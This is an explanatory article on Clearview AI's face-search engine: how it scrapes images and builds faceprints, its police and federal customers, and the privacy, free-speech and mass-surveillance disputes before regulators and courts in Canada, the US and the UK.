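# Clearview AI as a case study in debates on AI ethics and surveillance

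## What Clearview AI built and how the public found out

Clearview AI is an American company that sells police forces and other government agencies a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, and the software returns other photographs that seem to show the same person, each with a link to its source page. Clearview copied these photographs from social media, news sites and other public pages without asking the people in them. By 2026 it had collected more than 70 billion. Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded the company in New York in 2017. Few people outside policing had heard of it until January 2020.

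Since then, campaigners, regulators and scholars have used Clearview as a standard example in debates about AI. Some argue over whether photographs that anyone can view are also free for anyone to collect and analyse. Others argue over mass surveillance, because most people in the database have never been suspects. The company also comes up in discussions of dual use, which concern capabilities that can serve both good and harmful ends. The same search can identify an abused child or a protester, so someone has to decide which searches to allow. These arguments all depend on what the software does, which is less mysterious than its reputation suggests.

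### From a web page to a faceprint

The fullest public description of Clearview's system appears in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal's appeal judgment in a dispute between the company and the UK's data protection regulator. The judgment includes the findings of an earlier tribunal, which heard evidence from Clearview's general counsel in November 2022. The process begins with web scraping, the automatic copying of material from websites. One program searches the open web and gathers most of the images, while others target single sites that host many pictures. With each image, the scrapers copy its web address, any text beside it, a link to the social media profile it came from, and that profile's name and description. They also copy any data the camera left in the file, which included the location for about 2% of the images. They do not access password-protected pages.

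Clearview had earlier given a more modest account of its scraping. Ekeland (2020), a lawyer for Clearview, wrote to the science committee of the US House of Representatives that the company "doesn't intentionally collect names". Clearview told Canadian regulators much the same, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). It added that its crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file a site's owner can use to tell automated visitors to keep out. The British tribunal found that the scrapers did collect profile names, and that in 2022 Clearview's in-house crawler respected robots.txt but its outside contractors' single-site scrapers ignored it. Practice may have changed between 2020 and 2022.

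Software similar to the face detector in a phone camera then picks out the pictures with faces, and Clearview discards the rest. Before 2022, it kept the rest but didn't use them. Next, a neural network, a program that has learned its task from many examples, converts each face into a list of 512 numbers. Clearview's engineers call this list a vector, the term in privacy laws is biometric identifier or template, and the everyday word is faceprint.

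Nobody picks the 512 measurements in a Clearview faceprint by hand. The network learns to produce them through training. Terence Liu, who leads research at Clearview, told the trade publication Biometric Update that training aims to put "faces of the same person very close together" and so tell people apart. Training adjusts the network until its numbers achieve this, and a single number need not correspond to any visible feature of the face. Writers often simplify by describing a faceprint as a set of facial measurements. The law review article *Clearview AI's First Amendment*, for instance, mentions the distance between the eyes and the nose and the shape of the cheekbones.

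### Finding the nearest faces

Suppose a faceprint had three numbers instead of 512. An officer uploads a suspect's photograph, the "probe image", and the database holds two other photographs.

| Photograph | Faceprint | Distance from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | (2, 7, 4) | 0 |
| A | (3, 7, 5) | 1.4 |
| B | (6, 3, 4) | 5.7 |

The system calculates the distance by subtracting the probe's numbers from the other photograph's, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. For A the differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the distance is √2, or about 1.4. For B they are 4, −4 and 0, so the distance is √32, or about 5.7. The system also needs a match threshold, the greatest distance that still counts as a match. With a threshold of 2, the search returns A but not B. If A were not in the database, the search would return nothing, because B is further away than 2. With a threshold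 of 6, it would instead give the officer B, quite possibly a stranger. Real systems may measure closeness differently, but the logic is the same.

Clearview's service works the same way. The British tribunal found that it withholds even the best match in the database if the likeness is too weak. Otherwise, the officer sees up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity, with a green circle marking a very close likeness and an amber circle a weaker one. The results don't include a percentage or state that two pictures show the same person. Clearview leaves that judgement to the officer, and the later wrongful arrests depended largely on how officers made it.

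Comparing a probe with tens of billions of faceprints one by one would be slow and expensive. Clearview therefore stores similar faceprints near one another and searches only the small part of the index closest to the probe. Liu said that searching became a research problem once the database passed a billion images. Much of the solution was existing software. Biometric Update reported that Clearview's engineers combined Faiss, a free library for searching vectors, with RocksDB, a free storage engine. Facebook, one of the sites whose pictures Clearview had copied, had released both.

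A search gives the officer a set of links rather than a name. Ekeland gave the example of a Rembrandt self-portrait in a California museum. A search on it returned 325 matching pictures, but the app did not identify the painter. Ton-That told ID Tech that there was no concept of an identity in the database and that the company could not count how many different people were in it. This describes the software accurately, but a link may well lead to a page that names the person in the photograph. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, described a tool Clearview is now developing that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates.

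### One face against everyone

Clearview's software performs a one-to-many search, comparing one unknown face with every faceprint in a database to find likely matches. (Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one comparison, which checks that the person holding it is the owner.) Police had run one-to-many searches against mugshots or driving-licence photographs for years before Clearview. The main difference is whose faces are in the database. Mugshot databases hold people whom the police have arrested and can already name, while Clearview's holds anyone whose face has appeared on a public page, including children and people whose pictures somebody else posted. Clearview's database is also much larger than law-enforcement databases, according to the newsletter article *Steal Your Face*, which compared them with the 3 billion images that Clearview advertised in 2020.

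In live facial recognition, a camera films passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist as they pass. The system checks everyone but can identify only the people on the list. Clearview needs no camera of its own. Its users search later from a stored picture and can identify almost anyone.

In a brochure for police, Clearview AI offered to let agencies load their own mugshots and watchlists and search them together with the web images. Users can also set an alert for a face, and the system then flags new pictures of that person as the scrapers copy them. The British tribunal thought that a single alert revealed little, because the picture might have been online for years, but that a client who used alerts to follow someone over time could be monitoring that person's behaviour.

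### How the secret came out

The founders kept the company hidden, partly by giving out false details about its location and staff, until the New York Times published Kashmir Hill's investigation *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* in January 2020. Hill described the company's founding, its technology and how police had come to use it. The World Socialist Web Site took the headline of its article *Clearview AI facial recognition tool being used* (2020) from Hill's report that more than 600 US law enforcement agencies were already customers or users.

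Clearview answered in a blog post on 27 January that the tool was "available only for law enforcement agencies and select security professionals". A month later hackers stole its client list. The company confirmed the theft to Fortune (2020), and BuzzFeed News obtained the list, which covered about 2,200 organisations in 27 countries. Clients outside law enforcement included Walmart and the National Basketball Association.

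After that, Clearview changed its account of who could use the app. It first told the Canadian regulators that the app was only for law enforcement, then said that its terms had previously allowed security professionals to use it too. In June 2020, Ekeland wrote that Clearview had cut off all users outside law enforcement, but he acknowledged in the same letter that potential investors might still run trial searches.

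In 2021, BuzzFeed News published a table of 1,803 publicly funded US agencies whose employees had used or tested the app before February 2020. Together they had run almost 340,000 searches. Clearview had offered free trials, most with unlimited searches for 30 days, to seemingly anyone with a government or police email address, and had urged officers to try the software on friends and family. Officers did not need a superior's approval to sign up. Officials at 34 agencies told the reporters that they had found employees using the app without permission. The police department in Chula Vista, California, first said that its officers could not sign up on their own, then checked and found that some had.

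The numbers came from an anonymous source, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed them. Only 337 of the agencies, fewer than one in five, confirmed any use, while 210 denied it and most did not reply. The 340,000 searches include trade show demonstrations and officers looking up colleagues, so the total does not measure investigations. But 69 agencies at first denied that their staff had used the app and then found that they had, which makes the remaining denials less persuasive. The count is probably a fair guide to how widely the app had spread, but a poor guide to how much police relied on it.

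After March 2020, Clearview tightened the trials by requiring a superior's approval and an administrator to monitor use. In 2021, it also began requiring officers to enter a case number before a search.

### Growth and the federal contracts

Clearview kept collecting images despite the publicity. Ekeland put the database at 2.8 billion images in October 2019, and it held a little over 3 billion when the company became famous. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database* reports that it passed 40 billion in November 2023, double the figure 20 months earlier. Ton-That told the same publication, for *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*, that by June 2024 the database had reached 50 billion images and police had run 2 million searches. Biometric Update's 2026 profile of the company, *Clearview AI*, lists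 more than 70 billion images.

All these figures come from the company, and they count photographs rather than people. According to IAPP's *Clearview AI tells investors it could have 100B facial images*, Clearview told investors in early 2022 that it could have 100 billion images within a year, enough to make "almost everyone in the world" identifiable. More than four years later, its total was still well below that.

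Clearview's federal business has grown along with its database. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had run more than 8,000 searches by early 2020, signed a $224,000 contract that August. On 5 September 2025 it signed another, worth up to $9.225 million, about forty times as much, and committed $3.75 million immediately. The agency's entry on USAspending (2025), the government's spending database, gives two purposes: identifying victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases, and investigating assaults on law enforcement officers. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* describes the second as unusual, since it directs the software at people who clash with ICE's own officers. The contract papers are less specific, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which collects such documents, quotes a passage from them about supporting "a broad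 range of investigations".

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. By early 2020, its employees had opened more than 270 accounts and run nearly 7,500 searches without a contract. In June 2025, CBP paid a total of $45,000 for access for two Border Patrol sectors, Spokane and Yuma. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* reported from the statement of work that the February 2026 contract covers 15 licences for one year at $15,000 each, or $225,000 in total. The licences go to intelligence staff, including analysts at the National Targeting Center, which screens travellers and goods entering and leaving the country.

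CBP wants the tool for "tactical targeting" and "counter-network analysis", according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen 'tactical targeting,' 'counter-network analysis' with Clearview AI*. This suggests routine intelligence work more than solving particular crimes. The agency has said it takes no enforcement action based on the tool's leads alone. Six years earlier, many police chiefs would not have known whether their officers had accounts, but Clearview must now send CBP a monthly list of users by name, with their logins and number of searches.

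### Why Clearview became the example

Other companies held far more personal data in 2020, and Ekeland complained to Congress that critics were singling out Clearview while ignoring Google and Facebook. His complaint had some merit. Clearview was easy to oppose because it was a small firm, with just three employees who had access to the image database, and it had no consumer product that its critics might have been sorry to lose.

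People were alarmed partly because a small start-up could build this from ordinary parts. BuzzFeed News judged that Clearview's "most novel innovation" was to do what no other company had been willing to do, and the technical record supports this. Crawlers, face-recognition networks and vector indexes were all in common use. When Clearview AI announced a US patent on its platform in 2022, it advertised the combination of image gathering and matching as new. This suggests that the main obstacle had been restraint at the large technology companies.

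The example was also easy to explain because anyone with a picture online could assume that they were in the database, whereas a scandal over mugshots would have touched far fewer people. The facts about consent were simpler than in most privacy disputes, which get stuck on whether clicking on long terms of service amounted to agreement. Canadian regulators found that Clearview had not tried to get consent from anyone. The company argued that it did not need consent because the photographs were public.

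## Does a photograph being public make it free to use?

In February 2020, Google, YouTube, Facebook and Venmo sent Clearview letters telling it to stop copying pictures from their sites. Ton-That replied in an interview that there was a right to collect public data under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech. Clearview's lawyers later put fuller versions of this reply to courts and regulators. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

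1. The photographs are public.
2. Anyone may look at public information, copy it and analyse it.
3. Telling a customer what the analysis found is speech, and so is the work that leads up to it.
4. A search engine for faces is therefore as lawful as Google.

The argument that public photographs are free to use is stronger than it may sound. Historians, journalists and search engines collect public material about people without asking them, and few critics of Clearview want to stop that. Anyone who rejects the argument needs an objection that would not also rule out local newspaper archives.

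### Public to whom, and for what?

Clearview's photographs are public in the sense that nobody needs a password to see them. Privacy scholars have long denied that this alone makes them free to use. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information breaches privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Whether it does depends on who is passing on what kind of information, about whom, to whom and on what terms.

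A wedding photographer might put a picture on an open web page so that the guests can find it. A guest's cousin who looks at it is using the page as intended. If Clearview copies the picture and a police officer finds it years later, the recipient and the terms have both changed, and the guest had no say in either change. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) summarise the theory as holding that privacy depends on whether a flow of information is appropriate to its context, not on whether the information is public or private "in an absolute sense".

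Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and the philosopher Evan Selinger argue that facts that are hard to find are fairly safe even when they are technically open to everyone, a condition known as practical obscurity. A wedding guest's picture may have been online for ten years, but a stranger who saw her on a train could not have used her face to find it. Clearview's index lets its users do this, so she loses the protection that the difficulty gave her, even though no secret has been revealed.

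Obscurity and contextual integrity both have trouble with hard cases. Google also destroyed a great deal of obscurity when it let anyone type in a name and find an old court report, and most people have accepted that. If destroying obscurity were enough to make a service wrong, Google's search would be wrong too. Contextual integrity depends on norms, which can change. If scraping becomes routine, people may come to expect it, and it is then less clear that a scraper breaks any norm. Some pictures, such as a politician's portrait on a news site, were always meant for everyone. The scholars have a good case that "public" comes in degrees, but a regulator still has to decide which uses to allow.

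In 2021, Canadian privacy regulators had to decide whether Clearview could use publicly accessible photographs without consent. Canadian privacy laws let companies use some "publicly available" information without consent, including information in a publication such as a magazine, book or newspaper. Clearview argued that blogs and open social media pages were publications too. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial commissioners disagreed. They pointed out that the content of a social media page keeps changing and that its owner can decide at any time who sees it. If every open page counted as a publication, this control would mean little. The federal and Alberta exceptions also apply only when the person the information is about provided it, and other people had uploaded many of the photographs.

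The commissioners also treated the making of a faceprint as a collection of personal information, separate from the copying of the photograph. This does more damage to Clearview's argument, because Clearview made the faceprints itself and nobody had published them. In a brief for a group of federal lawsuits that other people had brought against the company in Illinois, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021) likewise argued that faceprints "are not publicly available information". California's privacy law has a similar rule. Hong and colleagues note that it exempts much of what people post openly, but not biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge.

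Clearview's defenders can reply that every analysis of public material produces something nobody had published. For example, a researcher who counts the adjectives in a senator's speeches also creates new data. The commissioners' answer depends on a faceprint being permanent, hard to change and usable to identify a person. This seems right, but it means the objection applies to biometrics in particular, not to all analysis of public data.

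The public-data argument is even weaker under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no general exemption for public information. It relaxes the rules for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but that doesn't cover a picture posted by a friend. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Clearview is contesting its fine there partly by arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

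Clearview also told the Canadian commissioners that a search of someone's face does no more harm than a Google search of their name. But someone searching for a name must already know it, and a face search can reveal it to someone who knows nothing else about the person. People can also keep their names private in public far more easily than they can hide their faces. When Clearview asked why the commissioners were treating it differently from other search engines, they declined to compare them and said that they had investigated only Clearview. Italy's data protection authority rejected the comparison in 2022, reasoning that Clearview, besides gathering pictures and making them accessible, runs them through its own face-matching algorithm to sell a biometric search.

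### Is a face search a form of speech?

In the United States, the dispute was mainly about free speech. The ACLU sued Clearview in an Illinois state court under the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a state law that requires companies to get consent before collecting a faceprint and lets individuals sue. Clearview asked the court to dismiss the case, calling its app "protected speech under the First Amendment", the Daily Dot reported.

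The First Amendment Clinic at Duke University's law school and the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer filed a brief supporting Clearview. According to the ACLU's summary, they argued that Clearview's end product is speech, because it tells a customer who is in a photograph, and that every step towards it must therefore be speech too. This is a serious argument, because if a state could not ban a true statement but could ban all the work needed to arrive at it, free speech would protect very little. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) also supports the argument. In that case, the US Supreme Court treated creating and passing on information as speech and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions.

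The ACLU replied that BIPA regulates conduct. It argued that the lawsuit challenged the harvesting of private information without consent and left Clearview free to collect and compare public images in other ways. Reporters face similar limits, since they may not burgle a house to get information, even if they may publish what they learn. The digital rights group EFF accepted that faceprinting has some First Amendment protection but argued for a weaker kind, partly because Clearview's faceprints do not concern a public issue.

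In her ruling of 27 August 2021, Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson accepted that the First Amendment applied. According to the Federalist Society's *ACLU v. Clearview AI*, she applied it just as she would have if Clearview had collected the data for academic or artistic reasons. She still had to decide how strictly to test the law. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state needs only an important interest that is unrelated to suppressing speech, and a law that burdens speech no more than that interest requires.

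Meyerson applied intermediate scrutiny. Law Street Media reported her finding that BIPA's exceptions for certain kinds of organisation did not appear to favour any viewpoint. The state's interest was the privacy and security of its residents, who have little recourse once someone has compromised their biometrics. EFF quotes her finding that the consent requirement was "no greater than necessary", because it gave people back control over their biometrics.

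Clearview objected that it could not run its business if it had to get consent. This is the strongest part of its case, because nobody can ask billions of strangers for permission, so a consent rule is close to a ban for a company like Clearview. Meyerson answered that the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without checking whether this was legal in every state. According to the law firm Willkie (2021), she described part of Clearview's defence as in effect a claim to be "too big to comply". Her answer is a fair reply to Clearview, which chose its method, but it does not quite resolve the general worry, since a later company that checked the law first would still be unable to get everyone's consent.

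The ruling let the case go ahead but did not decide liability. EFF reported that a federal judge hearing a group of similar lawsuits also applied intermediate scrutiny and rejected the defence. The ACLU and Clearview settled in 2022, so no appeals court ruled on the question in that case. Meyerson accepted much of the idea that scraping is speech but held that a consent law could outweigh it, although campaigners often treat the decision as a defeat for that idea. A state without a consent law may have nothing to outweigh the speech claim.

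### Would the same rule outlaw Google?

Clearview got its best result on free speech in Canada, from the comparison that the commissioners had declined to make. After their 2021 findings, the commissioners of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec ordered the company to correct its practices, and Clearview challenged each order in court. In Alberta, it also argued that if the exception for publications was as narrow as the commissioner believed, the exception violated freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

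*New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, by the law scholar Teresa Scassa, describes a 2025 ruling in which Justice Feasby of the Alberta Court of King's Bench found the commissioner's narrow reading reasonable. Feasby then considered whether a bot can express anything, and held that scraping may be protected when it is "part of a process that leads to the conveyance of meaning". The consent rule therefore restricted expression, and the province had to justify it.

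The province could not justify the restriction because it also affected search engines such as Google. The exception depended on where information came from, regardless of how it was used. Read narrowly, it excluded nearly the whole web, so a search engine would need consent from everyone named or pictured on the pages it indexed. Feasby thought this went too far, given how much people rely on search engines and that they can use privacy settings to keep their pictures out. He struck the words about magazines, books and newspapers from the regulation. That left "publication" in its ordinary sense, which he took to mean "something that has been intentionally made public".

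Clearview still lost because Alberta's law has a second requirement: a company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Feasby compared the two rules to a belt and suspenders, since loosening one leaves the other in place. He upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview's purposes were unreasonable. The company had taken more than 3 billion images, including children's, for commercial use, and it kept the faceprints even after the original pictures were no longer online. The people in the pictures had shared them for unrelated reasons and could be harmed by a match. Feasby thought that search engines used the same photographs for very different purposes, so the finding did not threaten the rest of the internet. He gave Clearview 50 days to report on its progress in deleting Albertans' data.

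Lawyers have drawn different lessons from the ruling. Sookman (2025) called it a "bombshell" and read it as leaving little doubt that search engines may harvest what people make public about themselves. Scassa called it a partial victory for the commissioner. Both descriptions are accurate, since Sookman's is about search engines and Scassa's is about Clearview. Scassa also notes that even the widened exception applies only if it is reasonable to assume that the person in the picture provided it. The web is full of party photographs, gossip and images that their subjects never agreed to, and privacy settings don't help people whose pictures were posted by someone else.

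Clearview has so far lost in both British Columbia and Alberta, but on different grounds. The British Columbia courts left the narrow definition of public information standing, whereas Feasby, in Alberta, widened it and relied on Clearview's purpose. British Columbia's Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's appeal on 18 February 2026, according to the law firm DWW. It held that the province's commissioner had reasonably found the images not to be "publicly available", according to Torkin Manes, another firm. Alberta's case was due before its Court of Appeal on 9 October 2026, according to OIPC Alberta's *Judicial Reviews*, the commissioner's list of cases.

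Purpose seems the better basis for deciding whether a public photograph is free to use, because it explains why the same photograph can be free to index but not free to turn into a police identification tool. It also explains what is wrong with Clearview's assumption that permission to do one thing with public information is permission to do anything with it. A rule based on purpose is less predictable, though, because a company can look up whether a source is on a list, whereas it can only guess what a reasonable person would find appropriate.

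### The same question about AI training data

Companies that build generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, which produce text or images, also train them on material scraped from the web. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, made the connection in August 2024, when she announced that she would not pursue Clearview further. In a statement published by her office, the OAIC (2024), she called Clearview's practices "troubling" and "increasingly common" because of the drive to develop generative AI.

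Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool to examine how much personal information such training data contains. This public dataset has 12.8 billion captioned images, drawn from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than 2 million times. The dataset was too large to inspect in full, so in April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random 0.1%, or 12.8 million samples. They used software to flag likely personal information, checked the flagged items by hand and scaled up the counts to estimate totals for the whole dataset.

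CommonPool's makers had tried to protect people by running a face detector over the images and blurring the faces it found. The researchers tested this by running a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 of the images. In 1,445 of them, it found a face where the first detector had found none. On inspection, 854 of these images showed real human faces, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. Those 854 are 0.85% of the images tested, which suggests about 109 million across the whole dataset, or between 100 and 119 million allowing for sampling error. Most of the missed faces were very small, so many would be hard to recognise.

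The researchers used a similar method to count résumés. A keyword search found 805 images of legible, apparently real ones. They matched 168 of these to people with a public online presence, requiring at least three shared details, such as a job title or graduation year. From this, they estimated that the full dataset contains 136,000 to 200,000. Some résumés listed the person's religion, disability or criminal record, or their children's birth dates. The sample also included credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates. The estimates are, if anything, low, because the searches used English keywords and missed people with private profiles.

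One caption in CommonPool named a high school student at a queer event. The student had given an interview and supplied the photograph for a news article, and the photograph ended up as training material. The researchers disguised the details of such examples. This is a clear case of what Nissenbaum describes. Much as with Clearview's database, a program copied a public web page and nobody asked the person in the picture. Anyone who thinks Clearview wronged people as soon as it copied their photographs should probably think the same of CommonPool.

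The analogy is weaker when it comes to how the images are used. Clearview's product identifies people, so it needs their faces, whereas an image generator does not. CommonPool's makers trained models on versions of the data with and without blurred faces and found that they performed about equally well. A model also doesn't normally return a list of pages where a given person appears. The difference is one of degree, though, because models memorise some of their training data. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers got image generators to reproduce more than a thousand of their training pictures.

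This difference might decide whether scraping is allowed under a test like Feasby's. Scassa thinks it entirely possible that he would allow it for generative AI, because the material is public and a reasonable person might accept the purpose. She is uneasy about this because Canadian law lacks the safeguards, such as privacy impact assessments, that accompany a similar permission in Europe.

In practice, people can also use a dataset for purposes its makers didn't intend. CommonPool's makers meant it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. The blurring is optional, and the files record where each detected face is, so a user could extract a collection of faces. The first detector found faces in about a quarter of the images tested, which suggests a few billion pictures with faces in all, roughly the size of Clearview's database in 2020. LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of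 the same kind, came with a warning against using it in deployed systems without careful study, but companies went on to train Midjourney and Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

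## Is it mass surveillance? The campaigns for a ban

Daniel Therrien, then Canada's privacy commissioner, said in 2021 that Clearview was carrying out mass surveillance and putting millions of innocent people "continually in a police lineup". Clearview has long answered that its software is a research tool, which investigators use after a crime to look for one person. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The company collects photos of nearly everyone it can find, and its customers then search for one face at a time.

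The campaigners' term is biometric mass surveillance. *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, published by Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European civil society groups, defines it as the "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" use of body data to identify or profile people in public spaces. When the coalition launched its petition, it described the practice in more physical terms, as the "blanket capture of every person's biometric data" in parks, stations and shops. Clearview hardly fits that description because it has no cameras. But the petition's legal annex counted public spaces "including online", and Clearview fits that wording almost perfectly.

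Clearview's collection of photos meets the definition by itself, but its customers' searches meet it only sometimes. An officer who searches for a robber caught on a shop camera is being neither indiscriminate nor arbitrary, whereas one who photographs a demonstration and searches every face in it probably is. The line-up comparison is also a little loose, because the software checks only the part of its index nearest to the probe image, so most people in the database play no part in a given search, though any of them might in the next one.

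Whether Clearview practises mass surveillance therefore depends largely on whether collecting data counts as surveillance before anyone looks at it. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made phone companies keep records of everyone's calls, and it treated keeping the records as itself an intrusion. Clearview's dispute with the British regulator raised a similar question about collecting images of faces.

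### What counts as monitoring

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview had no British office, and its British clients had run only 721 searches, all in a trial phase that ended in March 2020. The GDPR can still apply to a foreign company if its use of personal data is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. In 2023 a first tribunal found that Clearview did not monitor people itself, but that its customers did and that Clearview's work was related to this monitoring. But it ruled that the regulator had no power over Clearview because of the work its clients did for foreign states.

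The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, had argued that monitoring requires some kind of watching. She said the company only collected and indexed pictures, and nobody there could see the data. The judges answered with the example of a hotel that records its lobby on camera. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if no one ever plays the recording, they said, because it made the recording so that someone could watch it.

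Proops also pointed out that Clearview sorts its pictures by face and not by behaviour. The judges thought this missed the point, since anyone who wanted to monitor people's behaviour would file the material by person. They had seen the regulator's barrister question Clearview's general counsel about roughly 90 pages of material that the company held on one man. The pages included police mugshots and pictures of him with the same child over time, with a possible partner, performing a particular song, drinking, holding a large quantity of dollar bills and carrying a handgun. Clearview had gathered and sorted this material before any client needed to search for him.

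The tribunal also relied on Clearview's "Lunch and Learn" marketing materials, which presented the service as a way to learn about people as well as identify them. These materials made it hard for the company to argue that it could not know what its clients did with the results.

This ruling helps campaigners considerably, but it does not establish that Clearview conducts mass surveillance. The judges were deciding whether the regulator had jurisdiction, and their test for monitoring is low enough that a hotel lobby camera meets it. Because the test requires no watching and little analysis, it might also seem to cover ordinary search engines, although the judges limited it to data collected with a view to possible profiling of individuals. The ruling does weaken Clearview's best reply to the line-up complaint, which is that nothing happens to a person until an officer runs a search. If collecting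 and sorting already count as monitoring, only the question of scale remains, and Clearview's scale is not in doubt.

Clearview obtained permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. In *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, Crane (2026) noted that barristers from the same chambers were acting for both sides.

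*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the appeal's three grounds, drawing on a written argument by the campaign group Privacy International. Clearview disputes that it monitors anyone, that its work is related to its clients' monitoring, and that British law applies to services for foreign states. Privacy International, which intervened on the regulator's side, argued that one finding, that Clearview itself monitors people, is enough to defeat the whole appeal because the company claims no state immunity for its own activities. Burt reported that Clearview argued an order to delete data could end its business.

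Coverage from the week of the hearing reported the arguments but no decision. Even if the regulator wins, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which has not yet decided whether Clearview broke the law. More than four years after the fine, the parties are still arguing about whether the regulator had the power to impose it.

### How two campaigns came to Clearview

Reclaim Your Face began in late 2020 with 12 organisations, and its early targets were mostly cameras. Its members were fighting face recognition on the streets of Belgrade, in French schools and in the Italian city of Como. The campaign took up Clearview partly because of Matthias Marx, a German activist who complained to Hamburg's data protection authority that the company held his faceprint. The authority ordered Clearview to delete it. Reclaim Your Face's *How can you influence the AI Act* says the company deleted only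 Marx's data. If other cases were handled the same way, each European would have to file a separate complaint to be removed from the database.

In May 2021, Privacy International, noyb, the Hermes Center and Homo Digitalis filed complaints against Clearview with the regulators of France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the UK. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* reported that regulators had found the company's conduct illegal "across the board". By then the coalition was treating Clearview as a leading example of what it wanted to stop, though its main demand still concerned physical public spaces.

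That demand took the form of a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition that obliges the European Commission to respond if it gathers a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. The European Commission (2021) registered it in January, and the deadline was later extended to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic. The coalition had almost 65,000 signatures at the end of 2021 and claimed just over 70,000 in an open letter of 10 May, *Members of the European Parliament* (Reclaim Your Face, 2022). That was about 7% of the target with less than three months left, and the petition fell far short. Support was also rather concentrated, with Germans supplying almost 30,000 of the signatures.

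The campaign had more success with politicians than with its petition. In October 2021, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance by police. It also recommended that police not use private face databases, and gave Clearview as the example. The coalition then focused on the EU AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU was negotiating. In the coalition's letter of May 2022, 53 organisations asked for a ban, without exceptions, on remote face recognition in public spaces. The ban would cover companies as well as police, and searches of recordings as well as live cameras.

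Amnesty International's Ban the Scan campaign, launched in New York in January 2021, focused less on Clearview. Amnesty wanted to stop police from using face recognition for mass surveillance, whoever supplied it, because it thought the technology amplified racist policing and threatened protest. Its main example was Derrick Ingram, who organised Black Lives Matter protests. In August 2020, police surrounded his apartment for hours over an allegation that he had shouted into an officer's ear through a megaphone. Journalists filmed an officer outside with a printout from the department's own facial identification section.

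The main link between Clearview and the New York campaign is leaked data, obtained by BuzzFeed News, showing that the city's police had run more than 11,000 searches with the app. The data don't show that officers used it on Ingram. Amnesty later took Ban the Scan to Hyderabad in India and to the occupied Palestinian territories. In New York, it sued for police records on the surveillance of the 2020 protests, and a judge ordered their release in 2022.

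### If the match is wrong

Both campaigns combined two different complaints. In its May 2022 letter, Reclaim Your Face objected that face recognition had led to wrongful arrests, which happen when the software misidentifies someone. It also objected that the technology would destroy anonymity in public, which would result from the software identifying people correctly.

The best-known evidence on errors comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests software submitted by developers. In 2019, NIST found that many algorithms, when comparing two photographs, produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. Clearview was not part of that study, but it submitted its software in 2021 and ranked among the better performers. It has since advertised that the software picks the right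 face out of 12 million photographs 99.85% of the time.

A figure like 99.85% describes searches for people who are in the database. Police also need to know how often the software returns a stranger when the suspect isn't there, and this depends heavily on how many faces it searches. If two photographs of different people have a one in a billion chance of passing as a match, the expected number of false matches is the number of photographs searched divided by a billion.

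| Photographs searched | False matches at 1 in a billion | False matches at 1 in 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 0.012 | 0.00012 |
| 3 billion (Clearview in 2020) | 3 | 0.03 |
| 70 billion (Clearview in 2026) | 70 | 0.7 |

These rates are illustrative, not measurements of Clearview's software. With 12 million photographs, an officer would see a false match about once in 83 searches. With 70 billion, the same software would return about 70 false matches in every search, enough to fill more than half of the 120 places on Clearview's results page. The 70 pictures might show fewer than 70 people, since one lookalike can have many photographs online. Clearview's shortcut of searching only the nearest part of the index would not remove these false matches, because they are near the probe by definition. The database has grown about 23-fold since 2020, so the software would have had to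 become about 23 times better at rejecting strangers to keep the number of false matches level.

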